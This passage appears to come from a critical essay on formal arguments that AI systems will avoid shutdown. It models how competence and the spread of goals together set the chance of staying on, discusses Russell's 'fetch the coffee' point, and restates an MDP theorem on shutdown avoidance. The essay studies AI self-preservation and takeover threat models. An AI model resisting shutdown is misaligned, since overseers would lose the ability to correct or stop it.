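This is a good defence of two premises: that systems will choose actions for their outcomes, and that they will be competent enough to use their options. It also explains why good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger one. But it gives no reason to think that goals are spread evenly.

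To see why this matters, suppose that a fraction *p* of the goals training produces favour shutdown. A system does what its goal favours with probability *c*, which represents its competence, and otherwise tosses a coin. Its chance of staying on is

*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)/2.

If 10 per cent of the goals favour shutdown, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown rises from 50 per cent to 90 per cent as competence goes from 0 to 1. If 80 per cent of the goals favour shutdown, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Greater competence makes behaviour depend more on the goal, whether or not most goals favour shutdown.

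Better training may also change which goals are common. If developers reward a system for shutting down on request, an optimal policy for that reward will do so in the situations that training covers. An argument is therefore inconsistent if it assumes that training will produce optimal behaviour but treats the resulting goals as unaffected by the developers' choice of reward. One can still argue, as Ngo and colleagues do, that training will often produce the wrong goals, but this requires evidence about how training goes wrong.

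Another defence doesn't need an even spread. Carlsmith and Ngo et al. both repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. If developers mostly give systems tasks that take a long time, and they adopt those tasks as goals, most of the systems will have some reason to keep running until they finish. Clark's main argument is similarly limited to goals that require the agent to keep operating.

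This argument is probably the best basis for a prediction, because we know much more about the tasks developers assign than about all possible reward functions. But an agent that expects people to catch its mistakes may be better off if they can interrupt it, and Clark explicitly excludes such agents. The argument also makes the theorems unnecessary, since we can see without permuting any rewards that a long task requires a running machine.

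### A sentence that the theorems support

The 2021 sentence about deactivation should specify the kind of decision problem, replace "generally" with the share of reward functions that the 2022 result guarantees, and describe what is optimal instead of what agents would do to us. A true version is that in a finite Markov decision process, if an agent can either enter a permanent shutdown state or reach with certainty any of *n* other states where it can stay forever, then avoiding shutdown maximizes its average reward, counting ties, under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the permutations of any reward function.
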